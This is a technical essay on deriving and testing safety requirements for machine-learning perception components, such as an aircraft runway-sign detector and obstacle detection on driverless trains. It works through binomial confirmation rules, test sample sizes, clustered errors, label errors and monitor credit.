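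Pai also corrects the 2024 fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert system. The network can miss a sign while every part of the system is working, so the corrected tree classes a missed sign as a malfunction. It also counts the confirming software as part of the trained component. The budget therefore applies to the network and the confirmation rule together, and engineers can adjust one to compensate for the other.

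### Six detections out of twelve

The software confirms a sign if the network detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the component fails if there are seven or more misses. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin:

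P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12, which is 792 for seven images. With p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

Eight or more misses bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one approach in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget. The component uses up the whole budget when p reaches about 0.124. Pai limits p to 0.1 to leave a margin, so recall must be at least 0.9.

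The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the software demands:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.083 |

Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and permitted a miss rate of 0.19. Pai objects that they used a Poisson distribution with little justification. That distribution suits rare events with no fixed number of trials, but here there are exactly 12. By the binomial formula, requiring five detections at a miss rate of 0.19 would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs, twice the budget. But with five detections required, using the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial raises the permitted miss rate only from 0.17 to 0.19. Most of the difference between the two papers' miss rates comes from accepting five detections instead of six.

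The budget itself is open to argument. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a paper on an earlier sign-reading system, assigns level C to a version that warns the crew or brakes, whereas a minor hazard normally leads to level D. If a stricter classification made the budget a hundred times smaller, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the binomial formula would lower the permitted miss rate from 0.124 to about 0.06. Because such a large change in the budget only about halves the permitted miss rate, most of the requirement's safety must come from the assumption that the images are independent.

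### The 26,393 test samples

To find out how many samples a test of this requirement needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true average:

P(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of independent samples and ε is the tolerance. If engineers accept a probability δ that the sample misleads them by more than ε, they need

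η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124:

η ≥ ln(2000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

That rounds up to 26,393 samples. With that many, if the measured miss rate is 0.1, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.112. At a rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives one missed sign in about 9,500.

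Other reasonable choices require far fewer samples. Using the whole gap as the tolerance would take about 6,600. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative because it holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800 for the original tolerance. Neither calculation works for the training set, although the paper suggests bounding that too. Training selects the network that best fits those images, so the formula would need an extra term to account for all the networks training could have selected.

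The samples also have to be independent, and the 12 images from each approach are not, because they are taken only a metre and a half apart. So 2,200 approaches would supply 26,393 images but much less information than the formula assumes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 measurements, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines a data set about as large as the one needed here, with 25,028 rows that come from only 500 questions. For setting a threshold, the data set's effective size was between about 800 and 1,300.

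Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector's share of wrong detections stayed within a limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. The data were enough to decide 168 of 240 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but only five when they counted each continuous recording as one sample. One of their two data sets has 6,019 frames for such tests, but these come from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each.

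Counting approaches is the safe choice for the sign detector. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the share of images missed on each approach, so 26,393 separate approaches would be enough, or about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight.

### When the misses come together

More test data can correct the estimate of recall, but recall may be the wrong thing to estimate. Suppose that on 5 percent of approaches the sun is behind the sign, and the network misses the sign in half of the images. For the overall miss rate to stay at 0.1, the miss rate on the other approaches must be

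(0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.95 ≈ 0.079

With a miss rate of 0.5, all 4,096 possible patterns of hits and misses are equally likely. Seven or more misses occur in 1,586 of them, or 38.7 percent. On the other approaches, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 1.06 × 10⁻⁵. Over all approaches, the component therefore fails with probability

0.05 × 0.387 + 0.95 × 0.0000106 ≈ 0.0194

It misses one sign in 52, which is 97 times the budget, with a recall of exactly 0.9. Other patterns with the same recall give very different results:

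| How the misses fall | Recall | Signs missed | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 0.1 on every approach | 0.9 | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| Miss rate of 0.5 on 1% of approaches | 0.9 | 0.39% | 20 |
| Miss rate of 0.5 on 5% of approaches | 0.9 | 1.9% | 97 |
| Exactly seven misses on 17% of approaches, none on the rest | 0.9 | 17% | 860 |

The last row is the worst case. A recall of 0.9 means 1.2 misses per approach on average, and a failure requires at least seven misses, so at most 1.2/7 of the approaches can fail. By the same reasoning, recall would have to be at least 0.99988 to guarantee the budget under any pattern of misses.

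The clustering in the 5 percent example is mild, with a correlation of only about 0.09 between two images from the same approach. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for grouped samples, which is to divide the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation. For groups of 12 images, the divisor is about 2. A statistician who doubled the number of test images to compensate could correctly conclude with confidence that the recall is 0.9, but the aircraft would still miss one sign in 52.

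One of Pai's other requirements limits the share of misses within an approach to 0.187, the average plus one standard deviation, or about 2.2 images out of 12. If the images are independent, 11.1 percent of approaches exceed that limit, compared with 10.9 percent in the 5 percent example, so the check can't be used to distinguish the two detectors. If the limit applies to every approach, even a detector that behaves exactly as the model assumes will regularly exceed it.

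A faster camera would not help much either. If it took 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and the software required 12 detections, the failure probability under independence would drop from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to about 9 × 10⁻⁸. In the 5 percent example it would rise slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, because more images only bring the share of detections closer to about half. Sampling a signal more often adds less and less information, which is also why *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) corrects its test results.

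Measurements on real detectors also suggest that extra frames add little. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that warns when an object detector has probably missed something. When the monitor was set to catch 95 percent of misses, its false alarm rate was 0.83 with one frame and 0.77 with eight. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes an extreme case, a drone system whose software counts a model's last answer again at every detector cycle until a new one arrives. A single answer can therefore trigger a decision by being counted repeatedly, and halving the number of cycles per second makes this take about twice as long.

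*GateTrace* (2026) isolates the effect of clustered misses in software that follows people through crowded video and counts crossings. The software still found about 90 percent of the crossings after losing half of its observations at scattered moments, but only 22 percent after losing half in unbroken stretches. These gaps were artificial, so they don't show how real misses cluster, but they show how much the pattern matters when the average miss rate stays the same.

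### What the reply rescues

Pai replies that the binomial model is only for setting the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on real sequences with the correlations left in.

This preserves the requirement that the whole component miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs, which comes from the fault tree and does not assume independence. If engineers test complete approaches, the detector in the 5 percent example will fail on about one in 52, so they will soon notice the problem.

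A detector can have the required recall and still do much worse than random errors would, as the 5 percent example does. Verifying recall on real sequences doesn't rule this out, because the measured recall really is 0.9. Pai's argument for basing requirements on random errors therefore doesn't justify the recall figure. Pai reasons that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong, and that requirements based on them are therefore the tolerable worst case.

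A recall of 0.9 is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed exactly every third image would have a recall of 0.67 and never lose a sign. Developers can best use the 0.9 figure as a design target, a rough estimate of how good the network has to be before an expensive test of the whole component is worthwhile.

Testing the component directly would demonstrate the budget at 99.9 percent confidence after about 34,500 approaches without a missed sign, compared with 26,393 for the recall. However, a component that misses one sign in 20,000, as the binomial model predicts, would probably fail this test, because it would miss 1.7 signs on average in that many approaches.

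Engineers can also write the requirement directly for a period of time. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes examples from an aircraft perception system. One requires the system to detect a runway incursion within 10 time units with a probability above 99.99 percent. Another requires a runway detector to remain accurate for 10 time units with a probability above 99 percent. Neither depends on how errors are distributed within the period, so a supplier can't meet them with a good average alone.

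### False alarms and dirty lenses

All these requirements apply to approaches where there is a sign. Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one and leaves false alarms to later work. A network that reported a no-entry sign in every image would therefore meet every limit on misses. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic and suggests a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

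False alarms limit how far engineers can relax the confirmation rule. If the rule required only two detections in 12 images, even the detector in the 5 percent example would meet its budget, with a failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. But suppose the network also reports a sign in 5 percent of the images that contain none. If these errors are independent, requiring six detections would produce a false alert in about one of 90,000 sets of 12 images, while requiring two would produce false alerts in 12 percent of sets. The crew would soon ignore the alerts at that higher rate.

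False alarms cluster too, because an object that looks like a sign in one image will usually look like one in the next. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in a detector of radio links between drones and their remote controls. After eight seconds of repeated measurements, the detector correctly rejected all 20 recordings of background signals but falsely confirmed a link in 30 of 60 recordings in which only the remote control was transmitting. Similarly, a sign detector could pass a test on empty taxiways even if it mistakes some other red sign for a no-entry sign.

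Pai also leaves out robustness, meaning how well the network performs on abnormal images. The paper proposes dividing the permitted miss rate of 0.124 between abnormal and ordinary images, which would repeat the problem with the average. If dirt on the lens hides the sign on 1 percent of approaches, it adds only about 0.01 to the miss rate, which fits within 0.124. But those approaches alone use up 50 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs, so engineers would do better to divide that budget instead.

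### Giving the hard approaches their own budget

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do that for a robot that recognizes hazards such as wet floors with a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text. A hazard that is hard to detect now will probably still be hard to detect a moment later, so the paper sets aside part of the permitted risk for the worst situations, in which it assumes nothing about detection. For the rest, it uses a deliberately low detection probability and combines repeated looks as usual.

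Their robot moves at up to 0.35 metres per second and can look about three times in four metres. With a third of the risk set aside, they could guarantee that 90 percent of journeys would be safe. In simulation, the robot handled 93 percent of the tasks designed to lead it into danger. In one failure, the model missed a wet-floor sign in plain view, although it had recognized the sign in the other four trials. The permitted risk of one in ten is 500 times the sign detector's budget. Ravichandran and colleagues also give no rule for how low to set the detection probability to allow for correlation.

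The same division gives a third of the sign detector's 2 × 10⁻⁴ budget, about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, to hard approaches, where nobody can rely on the network. These must therefore be rarer than one in 15,000. The other two thirds are for ordinary approaches, where the binomial formula permits a miss rate of 0.116 instead of 0.124, so the requirement on the network hardly changes. The difficult part is now to show that hard approaches are rare enough, and in the 5 percent example they are 750 times too common.

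*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) models correlated errors much as the 5 percent example does, as a single event that disturbs several outputs at once. Software that acted on only one interpretation of the scene did badly under such errors, while software that kept a set of possible interpretations enlarged the set. However, the errors were synthetic and affected different features of one scene, not successive images. The paper varies the event's frequency and does not estimate it from data, so engineers would still have to measure it for their own airport.

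They can do so by measuring performance separately in each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does before weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. Engineers have to calculate the probability of a missed sign in each situation first and then average those probabilities, because averaging the miss rates for low sun and for other light gives 0.1 again.

Once they know which approaches are hard, they can also have the aircraft taxi more slowly. At 15 knots instead of 30, reaction and braking take only 28 metres, which leaves more than seven seconds for detection instead of 1.2. In that time the sign grows to three times its apparent size at 85 metres, whereas at 30 knots it grows by less than a third. The later images then differ enough from the early ones to give the network a real chance of detecting a sign it missed at first.

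## Showing by test that a requirement is met

The sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000, and a regulator will want evidence that it meets this limit. If the necessary test would take longer than the product will be in use, engineers have to change an earlier decision, such as the redundancy, the operating domain or the division of the risk budget. They should therefore estimate the length of the test before they settle the requirement.

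### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, such as one approach to a sign. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually make the test so long that a component exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Therefore, 3/p trials without a failure rule out any failure probability above p with 95 percent confidence. If the component fails once, the same confidence requires about 4.7/p trials in total.

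| Permitted failure probability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the sign detector) | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million | 9.5 million |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million |

BMW's two million trials for 5 × 10⁻⁷ thus become six million, because that calculation used an expected value instead of 95 percent confidence.

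At two signs per flight, testing the sign detector takes 7,500 flights, which an airline could manage. But the component has to be ten times better than the requirement to pass about three times out of four. Engineers can plan a longer test that allows a few misses, but they have to decide how many beforehand. If they keep extending the test until the result looks acceptable, they no longer have 95 percent confidence.

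A team that can run only 3,000 approaches can support a limit of 10⁻³ at best, which is five times the detector's budget. More training won't lower that limit. The team could instead give the alert a second source, such as a map of the airport's signs, which would allow the camera to miss more signs.

### What testing cannot reach

Two 1993 papers about conventional software are the classic statements of these limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a computer runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Engineers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

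Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

One of Butler and Finelli's calculations is more encouraging for a detector. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up quickly. For a system that receives one input a month but can be tested on ten a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside, but an aircraft meets only two no-entry signs per flight, and a computer can replay approaches much faster than an aircraft can taxi, although the approaches must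 first be recorded.

Simulation avoids that work. At ten simulated encounters a second, one computer could run 30 million in 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but point out that these tests are then limited by how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the supposedly correct answers. For example, a simulator that renders fog inaccurately will repeat the error however many encounters it runs.

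They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often attribute a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand to them. They think the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it, so engineers may be able to show that a detector meets a stricter requirement if it is easy to test.

### Borrowing earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine a new test with what they already believe. In the other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much this helps. In a simple case of their formula, an engineer's earlier confidence is worth b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ further hours without a failure,

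P(no failure in the next t hours) = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

An engineer with no earlier evidence has b = 0. If the system then runs for a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another thousand and a one in ten chance of surviving another nine thousand. For an even chance of surviving a million hours, b and t₀ must add up to a million. If the company will pay for only a thousand hours of testing, the other 999,000 must come from the engineer's prior belief, and the test contributes very little.

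When targets are more modest, engineers can reuse test results from an earlier version of a component. Suppose an earlier version of the sign detector completed 10,000 approaches without a miss. If engineers count all of these for the new version, they need only 5,000 more. This assumes that the new version is at least as good as the old one. If retraining has raised the miss rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴, two and a half times the limit, the new version will pass the shortened test 8 percent of the time, whereas it would pass the full test of 15,000 approaches about once in 1,800 attempts.

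A good development record gives only limited assurance about the next product. If all n products of a method have been acceptable, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is acceptable at (n + 1)/(n + 2), starting from no other knowledge. After ten successes, the chance that the next product is unacceptable is still one in 12, assuming the eleventh project resembles the others.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

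Dong and colleagues try to get more out of each labelled example. If a model classifies an image correctly, they also test it on many slightly altered copies, which should have the same right answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that no cell should contain two different right answers.
2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
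3. Draw random inputs within each cell and measure the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use, and add up the results.

In a toy demonstration with two input numbers and 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error was 0.30 percent. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use raised the average to 0.49 percent, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

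The space of possible images has far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues test a random selection. They use a second neural network to compress each image to a handful of numbers, from which they estimate how common the image is.

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. A HAZOP identified misclassification as a cause of the vehicle coming too close to an asset, and a fault tree connected the two. The vehicle's detector recognizes six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. They compressed each camera image to eight numbers and plotted the estimated failure probability as they sampled more cells. Weighting by use made little difference, because the vehicle met each kind of image about equally often. Training on deliberately misleading images lowered the estimate, even though average precision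 on ordinary test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

The study could not establish whether the detector was good enough. The plan was to set the vehicle's safety target by comparison with human divers or the operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but nobody had collected the accident figures. The fault tree therefore had no top-level target to divide among the possible causes of failure. The estimate also covers only the naming of objects, and leaves out their position, the timing of the reports and any image with more than one object.

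There is a further reason for caution. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method reversed the ranking of two models:

| Training | Error on test photographs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| With misleading images | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues assume that their data represents real use. If it does, then by Pai's definition the ordinary test errors are already fair estimates of the failure probability, and the first model is better. The other estimates differ because the method spreads its random inputs evenly through each cell, which amounts to adding noise to the pixels. These estimates are informative if the camera produces that kind of noise and misleading otherwise.

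Cells without any labelled example are a bigger worry for safety, because the method takes the model's own majority answer there as correct. A model that is wrong about everything in such a cell therefore gets a perfect score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a model has regions of very poor performance, but a safety engineer needs to find those regions most.

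### Giving credit for monitors and scope checks

A component can also meet its target by detecting some of its own mistakes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines tests, monitors and checks on the operating domain in one calculation. It returns to the stop-sign component, which must be shown with 99.99 percent confidence to have a failure probability of at most 0.002. Testing the component on about 4,600 signs without a failure would be enough. If it is tested on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149.

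That holds only if the car never leaves the intended domain, public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues suppose one use in 2,000 falls outside it, for example because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so they assume the component always fails there. These failures use up 0.0005, a quarter of the 0.002.

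A monitor can compensate for some failures by flagging them so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. If it flags 85 of the roughly 200 failures in the test, we can be 99.99 percent confident that it catches at least 30 percent of failures. A satellite-positioning check detects nearly every trip abroad, and these trips are assumed to make up half of the out-of-domain cases.

| Evidence taken into account | Failure rate that testing must rule out | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
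|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus a monitor for failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus the position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The position check counts in the calculation because engineers can estimate how often it works. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but do not count them. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs such a detector catches would require a representative sample of such inputs, which does not exist.

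The formula that credits the monitor ignores false alarms, so a monitor that raised a warning at every junction would get full credit for catching every failure. The requirement for a monitor therefore needs a second limit, on how often it may interrupt the car for no reason. The monitor must also catch the failures that matter in use. If the 85 flagged failures were all blurred pictures, the monitor might give no warning for a clear picture of a sign half covered by a branch.

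### Putting a number on doubt

All these calculations treat the test data as sound. Subjective logic is a way to include the suspicion that they aren't. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, build on a method that Herd and Burton published in 2024. They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to one. For r successes and s failures,

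belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a detector of traffic cones that found 2,334 and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is so small because it reflects only the sample size, so they add more by judgement to allow for weaknesses in the dataset. To convert the result to a single probability, they normally count half the uncertainty as success and half as failure.

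Counting half of the uncertainty as failure makes a strict target very hard to meet. Suppose the sign detector has passed a very long test without a miss, and its engineers admit to a 1 percent uncertainty about the quality of the data. Half of that, 0.005, counts as failure, which is 25 times the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. To meet the budget, they would have to be less than 0.04 percent uncertain, and nobody can judge their own doubt that finely. Still, the method shows, as the zero-failure rule does not, that trust in the data has to be about as strong as the requirement itself.

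Herd and Heinemann also update the three numbers while the system runs. In a driving simulator, they count a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Ten-frame windows without a violation raise the belief slowly, and a violation lowers it at once. They chose this rule over ordinary Bayesian updating so that operators get a prompt alarm, but the result is no longer an estimate of the failure probability. The method also uses the simulator's record of where every cone is. A real car has no such record, so it would need another sensor or a human reviewer to identify what its detector had missed.

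*CUBICS* applies the same logic to each driving situation separately. Its test detector found 16,101 people in street images and missed 8,549, a recall of 65 percent. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22 people. The estimate for fog ranged from 22 to 28 percent, depending on whether the starting assumption was pessimistic or optimistic. For clear days, with over 4,000 people, the starting assumption made no visible difference.

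Twenty-two people are too few to show that a detector is safe, but enough to show that this one has a problem. If the 22 results are independent, its recall for people in fog is below 45 percent with more than 95 percent confidence. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night. The detector missed it, yet the formula estimates a recall of 33 percent for such trucks, which is higher than the estimate for people in fog only because there is less evidence.

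Sorting test data into the wrong conditions can distort a recall estimate more than a poor starting assumption can. If a weather classifier wrongly assigned 1 percent of the people from clear days to fog at dawn or dusk, the apparent recall for that condition would double to about 50 percent.

### How a clean test can mislead

Engineers looking for weaknesses choose difficult test data. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, did this for a stop-sign recognizer and a model that outlines railway tracks, and the measured performance of both fell, as intended. Such a test is good for finding faults, but its failure rate does not apply to normal use. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians in fog and 0.1 percent otherwise. If fog makes up a fifth of the test but only a hundredth of real encounters, the measured miss rate is 2.1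 percent, while the true rate is 0.2 percent. Overstating the miss rate is an error on the safe side, but a test set with too little fog would understate it. According to Sahu and Carlan, ISO 21448 requires data that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

Label errors matter as soon as they are about as common as the failures. For example, a test might record 15,000 approaches to real no-entry signs. In 15 of them, the sun washes out the sign, and both the detector and the people labelling the recordings miss it. The test then contains 14,985 labelled signs and no recorded misses, so the engineers conclude with 95 percent confidence that the detector's miss rate is within its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The detector actually missed 15 of the 15,000 signs, a rate of 10⁻³, which is five times the limit, even though 99.9 percent of the labels are correct.

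The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the labellers mark 15 advertising boards as no-entry signs, a perfect detector appears to miss 15 signs, and somebody will look at those images and find the mistake. Nobody looks at images where the label and the detector agree. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure. With one wrong label in 1,000, their limit drops from 149 misses to 64. Under the same assumption, the sign detector could not be shown to meet its requirement, because the label errors alone exceed the limit. More labellers of the same kind may not help, since they could all overlook the same washed-out sign, but a survey of where the airport's signs stand would help.

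Testing repeatedly on the same data weakens the result too. A detector whose true failure rate is exactly at the allowed limit passes a test at 95 percent confidence one time in 20. If a team tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64 percent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, which makes a lucky pass less likely. But if the developers study those images and train on similar ones, a pass mainly shows that they have fixed the known failures.

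Retraining after the test raises the problem that Littlewood and Strigini described for bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit to how much worse the program may become. The only remedy they saw was another long run without failures. Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, so a team that retrains every month and tests each version on new data would need 180,000 approaches a year. The team would need less new data if a separate group kept the recordings secret, replayed them through each version and told the developers only whether it passed. The developers would still learn a little from each result, so the group would have to replace the recordings from time to time.

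An unchanged model can also stop meeting its requirement because the conditions of use change. Kläs and colleagues assume that the share of out-of-domain use grows with time, as new kinds of vehicle appear and authorities redesign signs. If it rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, it uses up the stop-sign component's entire budget, and without monitors no test result would be good enough. Test evidence therefore needs an expiry date, or a check in service that detects when the mix of inputs has changed.

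### Judging the whole car by its record

A company with enough cars on the road can count crashes instead of testing each component. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is strong evidence about the complete service on the roads where it runs. It does not depend on labels, a simulator or an assumption that sensors fail independently, and it includes crashes caused by hazards that no analyst thought of.

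The evidence is weaker for deaths, which are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, the zero-failure rule would show only that the rate was below one death per 90 million miles, which is close to the average of one per 74 million on all American roads.

The crash record of driverless cars comes too late to set a detector's requirement. Engineers need the permitted miss rate before they choose the sensors and train the model, when the car hasn't yet driven any driverless miles. The record also doesn't show how much each part contributes to safety. A low crash rate could come from an excellent camera detector, or from a mediocre one in a car that also has lidar and slows down near parked vans. A supplier therefore can't derive a new detector's permitted miss rate from the overall crash rate.

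The record is more useful for checking a risk budget afterwards. From logs of so many miles, engineers can measure how often pedestrians step into the road and how often one sensor detects someone another missed. In most budgets, both figures started as guesses. If a budget predicted 100 collisions over a distance in which 20 happened, at least one of its assumptions was too pessimistic, and engineers can look for it before setting the requirements for the next car.

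## Two safety targets for one function: obstacle detection on driverless trains

Driverless trains have no such record on Europe's main lines. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed tracks that people and objects can hardly reach. On an open line, a driver watches for trespassers, stalled cars and fallen trees, and a trained detector would probably do that job on a driverless train. Two German research efforts have worked out how reliable the detector must be. A group led from the University of Bremen started from a tolerable number of failures per hour, and the industry project safe.trAIn started from the performance of a human driver.

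European rules let developers justify a new system's safety by complying with a standard, comparing the system with an existing one, or calculating the risk explicitly (Tagiew 2023, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*). No standard covers obstacle detection on main lines, so developers can use either the comparison or the calculation. For the calculation, the limits are 10⁻⁷ per hour for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁹ per hour for one that kills several.

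### The Bremen calculation

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, consider freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they associate with SIL 3, and argue that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. In the railway table in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), however, SIL 3 covers rates from 10⁻⁸ to just below 10⁻⁷, so a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ falls in SIL 2.

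The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for a module with two camera channels. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does.
2. Estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Test whether the two channels' misses are independent.
4. Calculate how often the whole module misses an obstacle, using a Markov model, which describes how a system moves at random from one state to another.
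5. Combine three such modules, and brake the train as soon as they disagree.

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that neither kind of channel can yet achieve a miss rate below 2 percent, and they use 4 percent in their example. They assume two demands on the detector every 24 hours, counting both obstacles and times when something such as fog degrades the images.

| Design | Share of obstacles missed | Misses per hour |
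|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules (six channels) | 0.0000004% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its inputs produce the 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the table. This error doesn't affect the final result, which is about 300 times better than the target. In the model, faults in the sensors and voting hardware have little effect, so the result is essentially 0.04 to the sixth power. By this arithmetic, the train would still meet the target if each channel missed one obstacle in ten.

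That is only true if all six channels fail independently. At two demands a day, the target allows one miss in about 830,000 demands. If one obstacle in 1,000 is a dark object at dusk that no camera picks up, the hazard rate is at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit, however many cameras the train has. BMW's three channels could also fail together, but they used three different physical principles, whereas all six here use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the rate further.

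They also propose a test of whether the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, they identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two variables are related, to the two sets of pixels. This seems to be the wrong test, because two channels that correctly detect a fallen tree should both rely on the pixels that show it, so good channels could easily fail. Channels that rely on different pixels could pass and still both miss the dark object at dusk. The test also doesn't cover independence between modules, for which the design relies on different training and software.

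The method for estimating a channel's miss rate is more original. Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images that the network recognizes as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has come up. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many packets of cards someone must buy to complete a set. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 29 images on average. They then suppose that the network overlooks one further class, and calculate how many images they would have to draw to be almost certain of seeing one from that class. If they draw that many and none appears, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

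This can expose a whole type of obstacle that the developers forgot, but it doesn't reduce testing much. If the forgotten type makes up one obstacle in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 images to be 95 percent sure of including an example, the same number as under the zero-failure rule. Such obstacles must also be about as common in the database as on the railway. The tests are practical mainly because each channel is allowed to miss so many obstacles, which again depends on the channels being independent.

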